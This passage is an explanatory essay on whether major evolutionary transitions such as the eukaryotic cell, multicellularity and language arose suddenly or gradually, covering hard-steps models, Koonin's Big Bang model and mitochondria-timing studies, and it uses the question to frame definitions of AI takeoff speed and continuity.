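# Do major evolutionary transitions show sudden gains or slow accumulation, and what does the answer imply for AI takeoff?

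## Major transitions in evolution and the idea of an AI takeoff

A major transition in evolution is a change in which formerly independent units become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole, or in which living things begin to pass on information in a new way. Examples include the origins of the eukaryotic cell (a cell with a nucleus and other internal compartments), multicellular organisms, and human language. The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped these events together in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and biologists still argue over how quickly each of them happened. People who forecast artificial intelligence have since taken up the question. Some expect machines to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it in a short time, a period they call takeoff, and they cite human evolution as a precedent.

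### The lists of 1995 and 2015

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason why a lineage should become more complex over time, and no evidence that lineages generally do. Yet a eukaryotic cell is more complex than a bacterium, and an oak or a dog is more complex than an amoeba. They proposed that a handful of unusual events may account for the increase, and they looked for what those events had in common.

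They came up with two criteria. The first is that things that could replicate independently could afterwards do so only as parts of a larger whole, which happened in many of the transitions. The second is a change in the way organisms store and transmit information, as when DNA replaced the related molecule RNA as the material of genes. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, notes that the switch from RNA to DNA, the origin of sex and the origin of language all meet the second criterion without producing a higher-level individual.

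The 1995 list had eight entries. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cut them to seven.

| 1995 | 2015 |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to protocells (simple precursors of cells) | Protocells |
| Separate genes to chromosomes | Now the last phase of the protocell entry |
| RNA to DNA | Genetic code and prokaryotic cells |
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) to eukaryotes | Eukaryotic cells |
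| Asexual clones to sexual populations | Now part of the eukaryotic entry |
| No entry | Plastids |
| Single cells to multicellular organisms | Multicellularity |
| Solitary individuals to colonies | Eusocial animal societies (colonies with non-reproducing castes, such as ants) |
| Primate societies to human societies with language | Societies with natural language |

Szathmáry removed sex from the list because a mating pair is not a lasting unit. The pair does not become part of anything larger or give rise to further pairs. He also thought that sex arose together with the eukaryotic cell, though he left open whether it might return to the list. He added plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae photosynthesize, because they arose much later than the eukaryotic cell, when a well-established eukaryote took in a photosynthetic bacterium.

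The bigger change in 2015 was to divide each transition into three phases, a scheme that Szathmáry adapted from the biologist Andrew Bourke. In the origin phase, the units come together. Maintenance covers whatever keeps them together when some members could profit by exploiting the rest. In the transformation phase, the group evolves further into an integrated whole. In Szathmáry's account of multicellularity, cells that stick together gain from being large, the group then evolves control over when its cells divide, and finally a separate line of reproductive cells forms early in development. In his account of the eukaryotic cell, cells that periodically fused and split acquired the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's usable energy, and then evolved the nucleus and the eukaryotic forms of cell division. His sequence for language is more conjectural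 because words leave no fossils. In it, the first words appear among scavengers who confronted rivals over carcasses, then a protolanguage develops in groups where grandmothers helped to raise the young, and then syntax evolves under competition between groups with different cultures.

These phases make it hard to say how fast a transition was, because it has no single date. Two cells might merge within hours while their descendants took a hundred million years to become recognizable eukaryotes, and a biologist could truthfully call that transition sudden or slow. Szathmáry remarks, in passing, that every transition came in several smaller steps, and he concedes that biologists cannot yet distinguish the three phases in every case. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) use only two steps, the formation of a cooperative group and its transformation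 into an organism, and they expect the border between them to be blurred.

### Evolutionary individuals

An evolutionary individual is a unit that reproduces, varies and undergoes natural selection as a whole. A human body is an evolutionary individual, and a liver cell is part of it. The cell descends from cells that once lived alone, and it can still divide, but it cannot leave the body to found its own lineage, and its line ends when the body dies. Copies of its genes reach the next generation only through an egg or sperm cell, so those genes do well when the whole body does well.

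West and colleagues turn this into two conditions. The parts must depend on each other so much that none can reproduce outside the group, and there must be little conflict within the group. An animal meets both conditions, but certain slime moulds meet neither. Their cells can live alone for many generations and gather into a multicellular body only when the environment turns harsh, and some of them cheat by benefiting from cooperation without contributing to it. A honeybee colony qualifies as an individual by this standard, but human societies do not, because they meet neither condition.

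Language therefore fits awkwardly on the list. West and colleagues leave it out, along with sex and the genetic code. The philosopher Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (a paper that shares its title with the 1995 book), would also remove it. He finds the idea of a change in how information travels too unclear, and he thinks biologists have a better chance of a general theory if every event on the list is of the same sort. Szathmáry calls the double definition "a feature rather than a bug". He argues that new ways of passing on information accompany new individuals. For instance, a body with many kinds of cell needs a way for a dividing liver cell to produce more liver cells, even though skin cells carry the same DNA.

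The dispute is partly about words, and the broader definition is harmless as long as nobody infers too much from it. For example, finding that one transition was abrupt does not show that the others were. Even Okasha, who wants a uniform definition, warns that general principles may explain little about any one transition, and that a full account needs the actual sequence of stages.

### Three cases and a timeline

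The three transitions most relevant to sudden gains are the eukaryotic cell, multicellularity and language, which lie far apart in time. *Archaeal Communities*, a review of research on archaea (one of the two groups of prokaryotes, bacteria being the other), dates the appearance of life to almost 3.95 billion years ago. All life was prokaryotic for roughly the first half of the time since then, and perhaps for well over half.

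Eukaryotes arose when a bacterium began living inside an archaeal host. *The unseen world*, a 2015 essay, dates that merger to around 1.5 billion years ago, but estimates vary by hundreds of millions of years. Multicellularity has no single date because it evolved many times. Szathmáry counts more than 20 origins, of which only those of plants, animals and fungi led to what he calls "spectacular" forms. The oldest animal fossils are a little under 0.6 billion years old. Language is unique to the human lineage, which split from the chimpanzee lineage perhaps seven million years ago, so it arose within the last 0.2% of life's history.

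The three cases also differ in whether and how a larger unit formed. The partners in the eukaryotic cell were unrelated and brought different abilities to the merger, which biologists call an egalitarian transition. Most multicellular organisms grow from closely related cells that stay together after division, which is called a fraternal transition. Speakers of a language do not merge into a larger unit.

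None of these dates shows whether a transition was sudden. Language is recent, but it could have taken twenty thousand or two million years to develop. Eukaryotes appeared late, which could reflect a slow accumulation of changes or a long wait for one lucky event.

### A list without a top rung

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not draw up their list of transitions as a ladder towards human intelligence, though it can look like one when arranged by date. Some of the transitions led elsewhere: plastids led to plants and algae, and eusociality led to ant and termite colonies. Szathmáry also keeps a separate column for limited transitions, which he describes as still in bud. In these, new units such as lichens formed without giving rise to a vast range of descendants.

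Complexity can also increase without anything favouring the increase. Life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have. If lineages then changed at random, some would become more complex but none could become much simpler than the first, so average complexity would rise. Szathmáry treats this random walk as the null hypothesis, the explanation to rule out before looking for another. Okasha adds that the great majority of prokaryotic lineages never went through a transition and have stayed close to their ancient form. He does not think the evidence can yet show whether life has any inherent tendency towards larger units.

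Later writers have nonetheless used the list as a source of "hard steps" in the evolution of humans, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) mention in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Hard steps are events so improbable that their expected waiting time exceeds the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter, who began this line of argument in 1983, wrote of stages of "advancement". Mills and colleagues write that the phrase recalls the Great Chain of Being, the old ranking of creatures from low to high, although they acknowledge that Carter rejected the idea of evolution as progress with humans at the top.

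Szathmáry calls the divide between prokaryotes and eukaryotes "the biggest known evolutionary discontinuity". In a related objection, Booth and Doolittle (2015), in *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?*, doubt that eukaryogenesis, the series of changes that led from one to the other, deserves its special status. They argue that new discoveries keep filling in the gap, which weakens the case for an improbable run of events, and that the merger of cells involved poses the same theoretical problems as other transitions in individuality. They also observe that biologists have spent five decades proposing and rejecting features that might explain the eukaryotes' supposedly richer potential. Finally, they argue that the comparison is biased because humans, who are eukaryotes, chose the measures by which eukaryotes come out ahead.

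Whether eukaryotes rank above prokaryotes depends on the measure. All complex multicellular life is eukaryotic, so a biologist who ranks organisms by the complexity of their bodies will put eukaryotes first. But *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* points out that prokaryotes hold most of the biosphere's metabolic diversity. They have also survived two billion years alongside eukaryotes. Booth and Doolittle add that, in hindsight, every path evolution took was wildly improbable, including the exact series of steps that led to the red kangaroo.

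Their claim is limited. They offer no rival history of the eukaryotic cell and do not ask biologists to stop telling such histories. The charge of bias seriously weakens statements about which group is more successful or more important. It has less force on the question of tempo, because the number of steps between a prokaryote and the first eukaryotes does not depend on how we rank their descendants. The claim that the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes is filling in would bear on tempo, but it has to be judged by the evidence on how the eukaryotic cell was put together.

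### What takeoff means

In writing about AI, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its speed is simply its length. A fast takeoff might last weeks or months and a gradual one years or decades, though writers draw the line in different places. Continuity is a separate matter, and it concerns the trend before takeoff. A takeoff is continuous if someone who extrapolated from past progress would have got the path about right, and discontinuous if ability lands far above the extrapolation. (Biologists use "abrupt" in several senses of their own.)

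In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses world output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year, instead of a measure of intelligence. A takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

"Slow" is relative here. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, sustained throughout. A takeoff fails the test if the world economy goes from something like its ordinary pace to doubling in a single year without a four-year doubling in between. AI could also improve suddenly in a laboratory well before businesses put it to use, and the test would not detect this until output rose.

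A takeoff can be continuous and still very fast. Suppose that each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. Output starts at 100 and reaches 200 after 16 years, 400 after another 8, 800 after another 4, 1,600 after another 2 and 3,200 after 1 more. As a formula, output at time *t* is 3,200/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is a date 32 years after the start. The next doubling always takes half of the time that remains before *T*. (At *T* itself the formula gives infinite output, so a real economy would have to leave the curve before then.)

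This takeoff is continuous because one rule describes the whole path, and anyone who worked it out from the early doublings could have predicted the later ones. It is also slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. Yet output takes 16 years to gain its first 100 units and gains 1,600 in the final year.

The opposite combination is also possible. If output grew by 3 per cent every year except for one year of 20 per cent, that year would be a clear break in the trend. It would put output about five years ahead of the earlier trend, and growth would then return to 3 per cent a year.

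AI forecasters appeal to evolution because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Some see the rise of humans as a sudden gain and expect AI to repeat it, while Christiano attributes the apparent suddenness to a change in what natural selection favoured.

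## What would count as a discontinuity

Suppose a biologist scores the complexity of an animal lineage from fossils spaced a million years apart, and the scores run 10, 11, 12, 13, 43, 44, 45. The jump from 13 to 43 can fairly be called abrupt, but at least two quite different histories would produce it. Another kind of abrupt change might not affect the scores at all.

### Jumps, bursts and thresholds

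A jump is a gain made in one step, with no working intermediate. In this case, the lineage's score would go straight from 13 to 43, and no animal scoring 20 or 30 would ever have lived. The merger of two cells is the most likely biological example, since a bacterium is either inside its host or outside it.

A burst is a series of small steps taken much faster than the earlier trend. The lineage still passes through 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 43, but each step takes about 33,000 years instead of a million. Offspring closely resemble their parents throughout. The seven fossils look the same as they would after a jump, so a biologist can tell the two apart only with more closely spaced fossils, or with some reason to think the intermediates could or could not have survived.

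A threshold is a point at which a smoothly changing quantity begins to have very different effects. For example, suppose a population of 1,000 animals has a trait that slowly improves their chances. The quantity here is the average number of surviving offspring per animal, with one parent per offspring to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Surviving offspring per animal | Population after 20 generations |
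|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 122 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | about 6,700 |
| 1.2 | about 38,300 |

The offspring number rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the population shrinks when that number is below 1.0 and grows rapidly when it is above. The same change would therefore look steady to a biologist who measured only the trait and sudden to one who counted animals. "Threshold" also covers a shift in the rate of change, as in the series 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 19, 27, where the gain per period is constant at first and then starts to double.

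A single transition can involve more than one of these. For example, a jump such as a merger of cells may set off a burst or a slow accumulation.

### Gaps, delays and long waits

Extinction can make a gradual history look like a jump. If a lineage climbs from 13 to 43 at one point per million years, and everything in between then dies out without leaving fossils, only the organisms at 13 and 43 remain. Eukaryotes are in this position. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* that no living lineage represents an intermediate stage of eukaryogenesis. The eukaryotic stem lineage runs from the split between eukaryotes and their closest known living relatives to the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes (LECA). Its length therefore also depends on which prokaryotes biologists have found, and discovering a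 closer relative would shorten it without changing anything about the past.

A delay between an innovation and its effects is also easy to misread. Large complex cells appear in the fossil record at about the time oxygen built up in the atmosphere. In *The Great Filter* (1998), an essay on why the universe looks empty, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the difficult changes may have come earlier, in populations too small to leave fossils, and that they had little effect until the environment changed.

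Something similar may have happened after LECA. Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, built family trees from the DNA of nearly 76,000 species-like groups, many of them known only from genetic traces in water or soil. They estimate that the living branches of eukaryotes were already diverse nearly 800 million years before fossils directly show them diversifying. On that estimate, fossils alone make the expansion look much later and more sudden than it was. The dates are model estimates, and adding one disputed fossil moved the estimated date of LECA from about 1.78 to 2.05 billion years ago.

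A rare event can happen after a long wait, and people tend to confuse the length of the wait with the length of the event. Such events are the hard steps in Brandon Carter's argument. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares them to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy if there is time for hundreds of throws and hard if there is time for only a dozen. It takes 42 throws on average, and the chance of managing it within 12 is about one in four, but the event itself always lasts two throws.

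### Years, generations and shares of history

Whether a change was fast also depends on the unit of time. The table compares the eukaryotic stem with the human line since its split from chimpanzees. Kay and colleagues estimate that the stem lasted about 1.1 billion years on the archaeal side. The generation times are assumptions.

| | Eukaryotic stem | Human line |
|---|---|---|
| Years | About 1.1 billion | 6 to 7 million |
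| Assumed generation time | 1 day | 25 years |
| Generations | About 400 billion | 240,000 to 280,000 |
| Share of life's history (3.95 billion years) | About 28 per cent | 0.15 to 0.18 per cent |

The eukaryotic stem is about 170 times as long as the human line in years, and about 1.5 million times as long in generations. If its cells had divided only once a year, it would still be roughly 4,000 times as long in generations.

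Natural selection works through births and deaths, so generations are the better unit for judging whether a lineage had time for many small steps. People who call the rise of humans sudden usually have the bottom row in mind, which makes human evolution look instantaneous. Counted in generations, the human line had enough time. A trait that grew by 0.001 per cent per generation, far too little for anyone to notice, would be 13 times its original size after 260,000 generations.

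These figures are also upper limits, since the important changes may have filled only a small part of either interval.

The size of the change matters as well. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, calls the origin of the eukaryotic cell arguably the greatest jump in complexity in the history of life, and notes that a typical eukaryotic cell has about 1,000 times the volume of a typical prokaryotic one. That is about ten doublings, or one every 110 million years if they were spread evenly over 1.1 billion years. We don't know whether cells grew evenly, but the example shows how a difference that looks sudden when we compare living groups could have accumulated very slowly.

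### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, needed a stricter definition when it went looking for sudden advances in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of earlier progress that arrive at once:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years elapsed

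Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. It now scores 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, AI Impacts projects it forward at its growth rate. It records discontinuities of more than 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years large.

Progress that only returns a technology to its long-run trend does not count as a discontinuity. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress overnight, the two terms cancel and the discontinuity is zero. This rule is sensible for finding departures from a long-run trend, but it excludes some changes that people living through them would call sudden.

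The result depends heavily on which stretch of the past counts as the trend. Suppose a measure stood at 100 in 1900, 110 in 1960, 170 in 1990 and 260 in 2000. The last point is a discontinuity of about 106 years measured against average progress since 1900, but 35 years measured against progress since 1960. AI Impacts lets its researchers use their judgement in such choices, and separately marks cases as "robust" if they clearly break with an established trend. The choice of measure also matters. A new cotton gin might greatly increase the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day but barely affect the number of injuries.

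AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, lists ten events that produced robust discontinuities of more than a century in at least one measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust ones. The researchers looked for sudden advances, so these counts show that large discontinuities occur but give little idea of how often.

The formula gives a discontinuity of 29 million years for the fossil scores at the start of this section. The result is the same for a jump or a burst, because the formula uses only the points on either side of the gap. It is hard to apply to the real transitions because biologists have no regular series of measurements and no agreed scale of complexity. They have mostly had to argue from the differences between living groups of organisms.

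### The Biological Big Bang

Eugene Koonin, who studies genome evolution, has used those differences to make a general case for abruptness. In *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* (2007), he argued that whenever a new class of biological entity arose, its main types appeared suddenly, with their characteristic features in place and no detectable intermediates between them. His examples include viruses, the folded shapes of proteins, and the two kinds of prokaryote and the main groups within each. They also include the supergroups of eukaryotes (the five or six largest branches, one of which contains both animals and fungi) and the animal phyla, such as molluscs and arthropods.

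Much of Koonin's evidence comes from family trees that biologists reconstruct by comparing genes. At each of his transitions, the deepest branches are extremely short and unreliable, and different genes give different trees. It is also hard to work out what sort of cell the common ancestor of archaea and bacteria could have been, because their membranes are chemically distinct and their core DNA-copying enzymes are unrelated.

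Koonin's explanation is that evolution alternates between a fast phase and a slow one. In the fast phase, entities exchange, fuse and recombine their genetic material so freely that separate lineages do not exist. Occasionally, one of the many resulting combinations is stable and efficient enough to found a lineage. Exchange then tapers off, and the new lineage evolves slowly and branches like a tree. For eukaryotes, Koonin proposed that the bacterium that became the mitochondrion set off the fast phase by flooding its host's chromosomes with genes. Early eukaryotes then took in other cells, and each supergroup began with a different such partnership. Koonin named the model after the Big Bang because some cosmologists describe a similar switch from rapid to slow expansion.

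He insisted that the two phases differ in mechanism as well as speed. Even so, what he describes is mostly a burst of many exchanges in a short time. Only some of them, such as the capture of the mitochondrion, look like jumps.

The paper's reviewers found weak points in the mechanism. William Martin objected that the supergroups all share one endosymbiont, the mitochondrion, and show little sign of any others, apart from the plants and some algae. Koonin acknowledged that he was speculating but thought some lineages could have lost their partners without leaving an obvious trace. Sergei Maslov doubted that animals could have swapped genes on a large scale during the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appear in the fossil record within a geologically short time. Koonin agreed to leave the cause of that episode open, so his mechanism does not cover every case in which he sees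 the pattern.

Gradualists explain the pattern without a special phase. If a lineage branched twice, 10 million years apart, about 1.5 billion years ago, only mutations from those 10 million years would record which branch came first, and later mutations would have had 1.5 billion years to overwrite them. Biologists would now find an unresolvable bush even if every change had been small and every lineage ordinary. If the intermediate forms also died out, the surviving types would look as if they had appeared fully formed. Koonin knew this explanation and described it as the usual one. We would expect short, tangled branches on either account, so finding them does not favor one over the other.

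Koonin did propose a test of the model. He wrote that definitively resolving the deep branches of bacteria, archaea or eukaryotes would substantially undermine it. For eukaryotes, the evidence has moved somewhat against the model. Sandin and colleagues could take the order of ambiguous deep branches from a consensus of published genetic studies, but they still had to run their analysis with two alternative positions for the root of the tree.

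A more basic problem is that the bush of supergroups formed after LECA. It may show that eukaryotes diversified quickly, but we can infer little from it about how long the first complete eukaryotic cell took to evolve. Koonin described that earlier period as extremely eventful, "even if temporally brief", but Kay and colleagues estimate that it lasted about 600 million years even on the bacterial side, where the stem is shorter.

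### Punctuated equilibrium

Koonin also mentions punctuated equilibrium, a theory that the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972. They held that most species change little for most of their existence and that change is concentrated in short episodes when a new species branches off.

"Short" here means short by geological standards. An episode of 50,000 years is 1 per cent of the life of a species that lasts 5 million years, and it could easily fall within a single layer of rock. But animals with one generation a year would go through 50,000 generations in that time. The bursts that the theory describes therefore do not require jumps from one generation to the next.

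Punctuated equilibrium is also a theory about species, and a new species need not be organized in a new way. A snail species that branches off from another has the same kinds of cells arranged into the same sort of body. A lineage could follow Eldredge and Gould's pattern for a hundred million years without getting any closer to a major transition, and a transition could also come about through steady change. Koonin calls his model compatible with punctuated equilibrium "in the broad sense", and claiming much more than that would be a mistake.

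### Hard steps

Some writers infer from the lateness of transitions that they were abrupt. The best-developed account of that lateness is Carter's hard-steps model, which starts from the observation that humans appeared after a large part of the Earth's habitable period had passed. Carter argued that if intelligent life normally evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it normally takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, most planets never produce it, and the few that do will tend to produce it late.

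In the model, *n* steps must happen in a fixed order within a time *T*. Once one step is complete, the next has a constant chance of happening per year, so small that the average wait for it would be much longer than *T*. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they are on average *T*/(*n* + 1) apart, however hard each of them is.

When a step is very unlikely, its chance of happening in any given year is almost the same early or late in the planet's history. Every set of dates for the *n* steps is therefore about equally likely, as long as the steps are in the right order. Making one step ten times harder makes every set ten times less likely, so success becomes rarer, but the relative odds of the sets don't change. Given success, then, the dates are like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, which all have the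 same average length.

With four hard steps in 5 billion years, the average interval is 5/(4 + 1), or 1 billion years. The steps fall on average at 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, with 1 billion left at the end. If each step had an average wait of 50 billion years, about one planet in 250,000 would complete all four within that time. Raising one of the waits to 500 billion years would reduce this to about one in 2.5 million, but the intervals on successful planets would still average about 1 billion years.

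Hanson illustrates the point with a burglar who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each.

| Dials on the lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The last two take about a quarter of an hour each, even though one is ten times harder than the other. On average, about a quarter of an hour is also left at the end.

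The mathematics implies that the chance of having completed all *n* steps rises with the *n*th power of the time elapsed, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. This also applies outside astronomy. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) gives cancer as a case where the timing does follow a power law. A human cancer typically requires six or seven hard mutations.

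It is harder to establish whether the history of life fits the model. Carter assumed that the Earth will have been habitable for about 6 billion years in total and found that six steps matched best: the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, eukaryotes, sex, large animals and humans. Mills and colleagues use five popular candidates, leaving out sex, and find an average gap of 0.84 billion years between them. They accept that this spacing makes the model more plausible.

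But this test is not demanding, because intervals can vary widely around the average under the model. With four steps in 5 billion years, about 15 per cent of intervals would be shorter than 200 million years and about 13 per cent would be longer than 2 billion. Many timelines with no hard steps would also pass.

The hard-steps model doesn't show how quickly any of the changes took place. It treats each step as instantaneous and all the time between steps as waiting. For example, a billion-year wait for eukaryotes could have ended with a merger that took a few hours. The model also allows for slow changes, because *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* adds fixed delays that reduce the time available for the hard steps.

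The hard-step model also cannot serve as evidence against slow accumulation, because it assumes there is no partial progress. Hanson describes a hard step as a search in which failure today hardly affects the chance of success tomorrow. If a lineage spent the billion years collecting useful parts, its chances improved over time, and the basic model does not describe it.

The pattern changes again if progress can be lost. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, add catastrophes that can undo a transition. The lineages that complete the transitions will often be those that took each step before losing the previous one, so their successful steps can come close together. A cluster of transitions therefore would not show that each one was quick.

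### Oxygen and lost rivals

Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why intelligent life should arrive late if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues, who include Earth scientists, think the obvious reason is that for most of its history the Earth was unfit for humans and for some of our ancestors.

Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and it settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. People today cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of that level, so on this estimate humans could not have lasted anywhere on Earth for the first 91 per cent of its history. No improbable event is needed to explain why they did not appear in that time.

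The case is weaker for the earlier transitions. Eukaryotes seem to have needed less than 0.5 per cent of today's oxygen level, which was available from about 2.2 billion years ago, and Kay and colleagues date LECA to some 400 to 500 million years later. Animals may have needed between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and geologists disagree about whether the air already contained that much long before animals evolved. Mills and colleagues also suggest nutrients, temperature and other conditions as possible limits. They say that a suitable environment explains why a change did not happen earlier, but not how it happened.

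In 2007, Carter preferred to treat the rise of oxygen as a consequence of hard steps in evolution, such as the origin of photosynthesizing bacteria. Mills and colleagues reply that once those bacteria existed, an oxygen-rich atmosphere may have been only a matter of time. They concede that if the rise of oxygen depended on luck, a version of the hard-steps model still holds, with geological steps in place of biological ones.

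They also question the other main argument for hard steps, that each candidate seems to have happened only once. Extinction could have removed the other cases. They draw on work by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who looked at groups that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently. Of those with a fossil record, half to three-quarters contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily vanish. *Paulinella*, an amoeba, acquired a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that plastids had evolved twice. Still, the event does not look common, with only two known origins in more than a billion years.

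Alternatively, the first arrivals may have shut out later ones. An established group can occupy the available habitats and outcompete any newcomer that is just starting to evolve the same ability. It can also destroy the conditions in which it arose, as photosynthesizing bacteria did when they filled the air with oxygen, making it unsuitable for a second origin of life. Mills and colleagues think this could explain why animals, for example, have no close counterpart, but they are arguing from what could have happened. Booth and Doolittle, who are otherwise sympathetic to the view that eukaryotes are nothing special, called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that modern eukaryotes drove all their near relatives to extinction.

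Mills and colleagues propose to test the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted, by examining the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If oxygen-rich air is common on the older planets, neither the origin of life nor the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis can have been a hard step.

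## How long the eukaryotic cell took to assemble

A eukaryotic cell has four major features that prokaryotes lack or have only in simpler form, but the hard-steps model treats the origin of eukaryotes as a single event. The nucleus encloses the DNA. A system of internal membranes makes proteins and fats, sends them around the cell and digests food. The cytoskeleton, a network of protein filaments, supports the cell and separates the chromosomes when it divides. Mitochondria use oxygen to release energy from food.

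LECA already had all four. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (Javaux, 2025) summarizes the current view that it was a single-celled predator, at most 25 micrometres across, that swam with flagella, swallowed bacteria and sometimes reproduced sexually.

### Why living species do not show the order

Living species with some eukaryotic features but not others could help show which features came first, but nobody has found a eukaryote whose ancestors never had mitochondria. Several single-celled eukaryotes lack ordinary mitochondria, and biologists once thought their lineages had split off before the merger. Later work showed that their ancestors had mitochondria and lost or reduced them. A recent proposal held that one such group, the metamonads, got its reduced organelles from a separate merger. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points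 to a common origin of mitochondria* tests this by tracing where metamonad proteins came from, and the results fit a single merger shared by all eukaryotes.

The Asgard archaea, which biologists discovered about a decade ago, are on the other side of the gap. Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira (2026) describe them in *Asgard archaea* as the closest known prokaryotic relatives of eukaryotes and the likely source of the host cell. They have genes for many proteins typical of eukaryotes, but their cells look simpler than their genes suggest. *Peculiar morphology of Asgard archaeal cells close to the prokaryote-eukaryote boundary* reviews microscope studies of two species. The studies found long, branching protrusions and a cytoskeleton of actin, a protein eukaryotes also use, but no eukaryote-like compartments. Javaux cautions that living Asgards have had more than two billion years to change,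 so we don't know how closely they resemble the ancestor.

### Mitochondria early or late

Biologists disagree most about when the mitochondrion arrived. In mitochondria-early accounts, a simple archaeon acquired a bacterium first, and the other eukaryotic features evolved afterwards. In the best-known version, the hydrogen hypothesis, William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998 that the archaeon lived on hydrogen the bacterium gave off. In mitochondria-late accounts, the host evolved much of its cytoskeleton and internal membranes before it acquired the bacterium. In some versions, the host could already swallow other cells, and the mitochondrion descends from one it failed to digest.

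How suddenly the eukaryotic cell arose depends partly on when it acquired the mitochondrion. If the mitochondrion came first, that single gain could have set off all the other changes, perhaps in a burst and perhaps by supplying the energy for a larger cell. If it came late, much of the cell's complexity accumulated without it.

In *Late acquisition of mitochondria by a host with chimaeric prokaryotic ancestry*, Pittis and Gabaldón (2016) tried to settle the order using 1,078 gene families traced back to LECA. For each family they measured the stem, the branch of the gene's tree that runs from its last ancestor shared with prokaryotes to LECA. A stem can be long because much time passed or because the gene evolves quickly, so they divided its length by the typical length of the branches from LECA to the present, which cover the same time for every gene. If one gene has a stem of 0.3 and later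 branches of 1.0, and another evolves twice as fast and has a stem of 0.6 and later branches of 2.0, both score 0.3.

Genes from the Alphaproteobacteria, the group of bacteria that gave rise to mitochondria, had some of the shortest stems. Genes of archaeal origin had the longest, and genes that work in the internal membranes tended to fall in between. Pittis and Gabaldón concluded that the mitochondrion was one of the last additions. As a check, they looked at genes from the bacterium that became the plastid, which everyone agrees arrived later, and their stems were shorter still.

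Later work has criticised the method, most directly *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Genes for the mitochondrion's energy-releasing machinery presumably all arrived with the same bacterium, so their stems should be similar in length, but Tobiasson and colleagues found that the adjusted lengths varied more than a hundredfold. They suggest that stem length partly reflects how much a gene had to change to work in its new host. They also found that the pattern Pittis and Gabaldón had reported held only among the longer stems. Among the shorter 70 per cent, genes from Alphaproteobacteria had longer stems than Asgard genes.

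Extinct donors are another possible source of error. If a gene came from a lineage that has died out, its nearest living relative is more distant, and the transfer looks older than it was. *Phylogeny-aware Simulations Suggest a Low Impact of Unsampled Lineages* (Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and Gabaldón, 2025) found that the method reversed the order of two transfers from such lineages in about 18 to 21 per cent of simulated cases. That error rate is tolerable if many genes support the same order, but the finding does not address the hundredfold spread.

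The newest result again supports a late mitochondrion. Chen, Stefely and colleagues (*Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, 2026) combined laboratory inventories of mitochondrial proteins from eight species with predictions for about 200. On average, mitochondrial proteins had later estimated origins than those of the nucleus, cytoskeleton and main internal membranes. This held whether or not the proteins came from the original bacterium, so an unusual rate of change in the bacterium's genes can't be the whole explanation. But Chen and colleagues measured time by stem length, as Pittis and Gabaldón did, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than the same result from a different method would be.

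### How to date a duplicated gene

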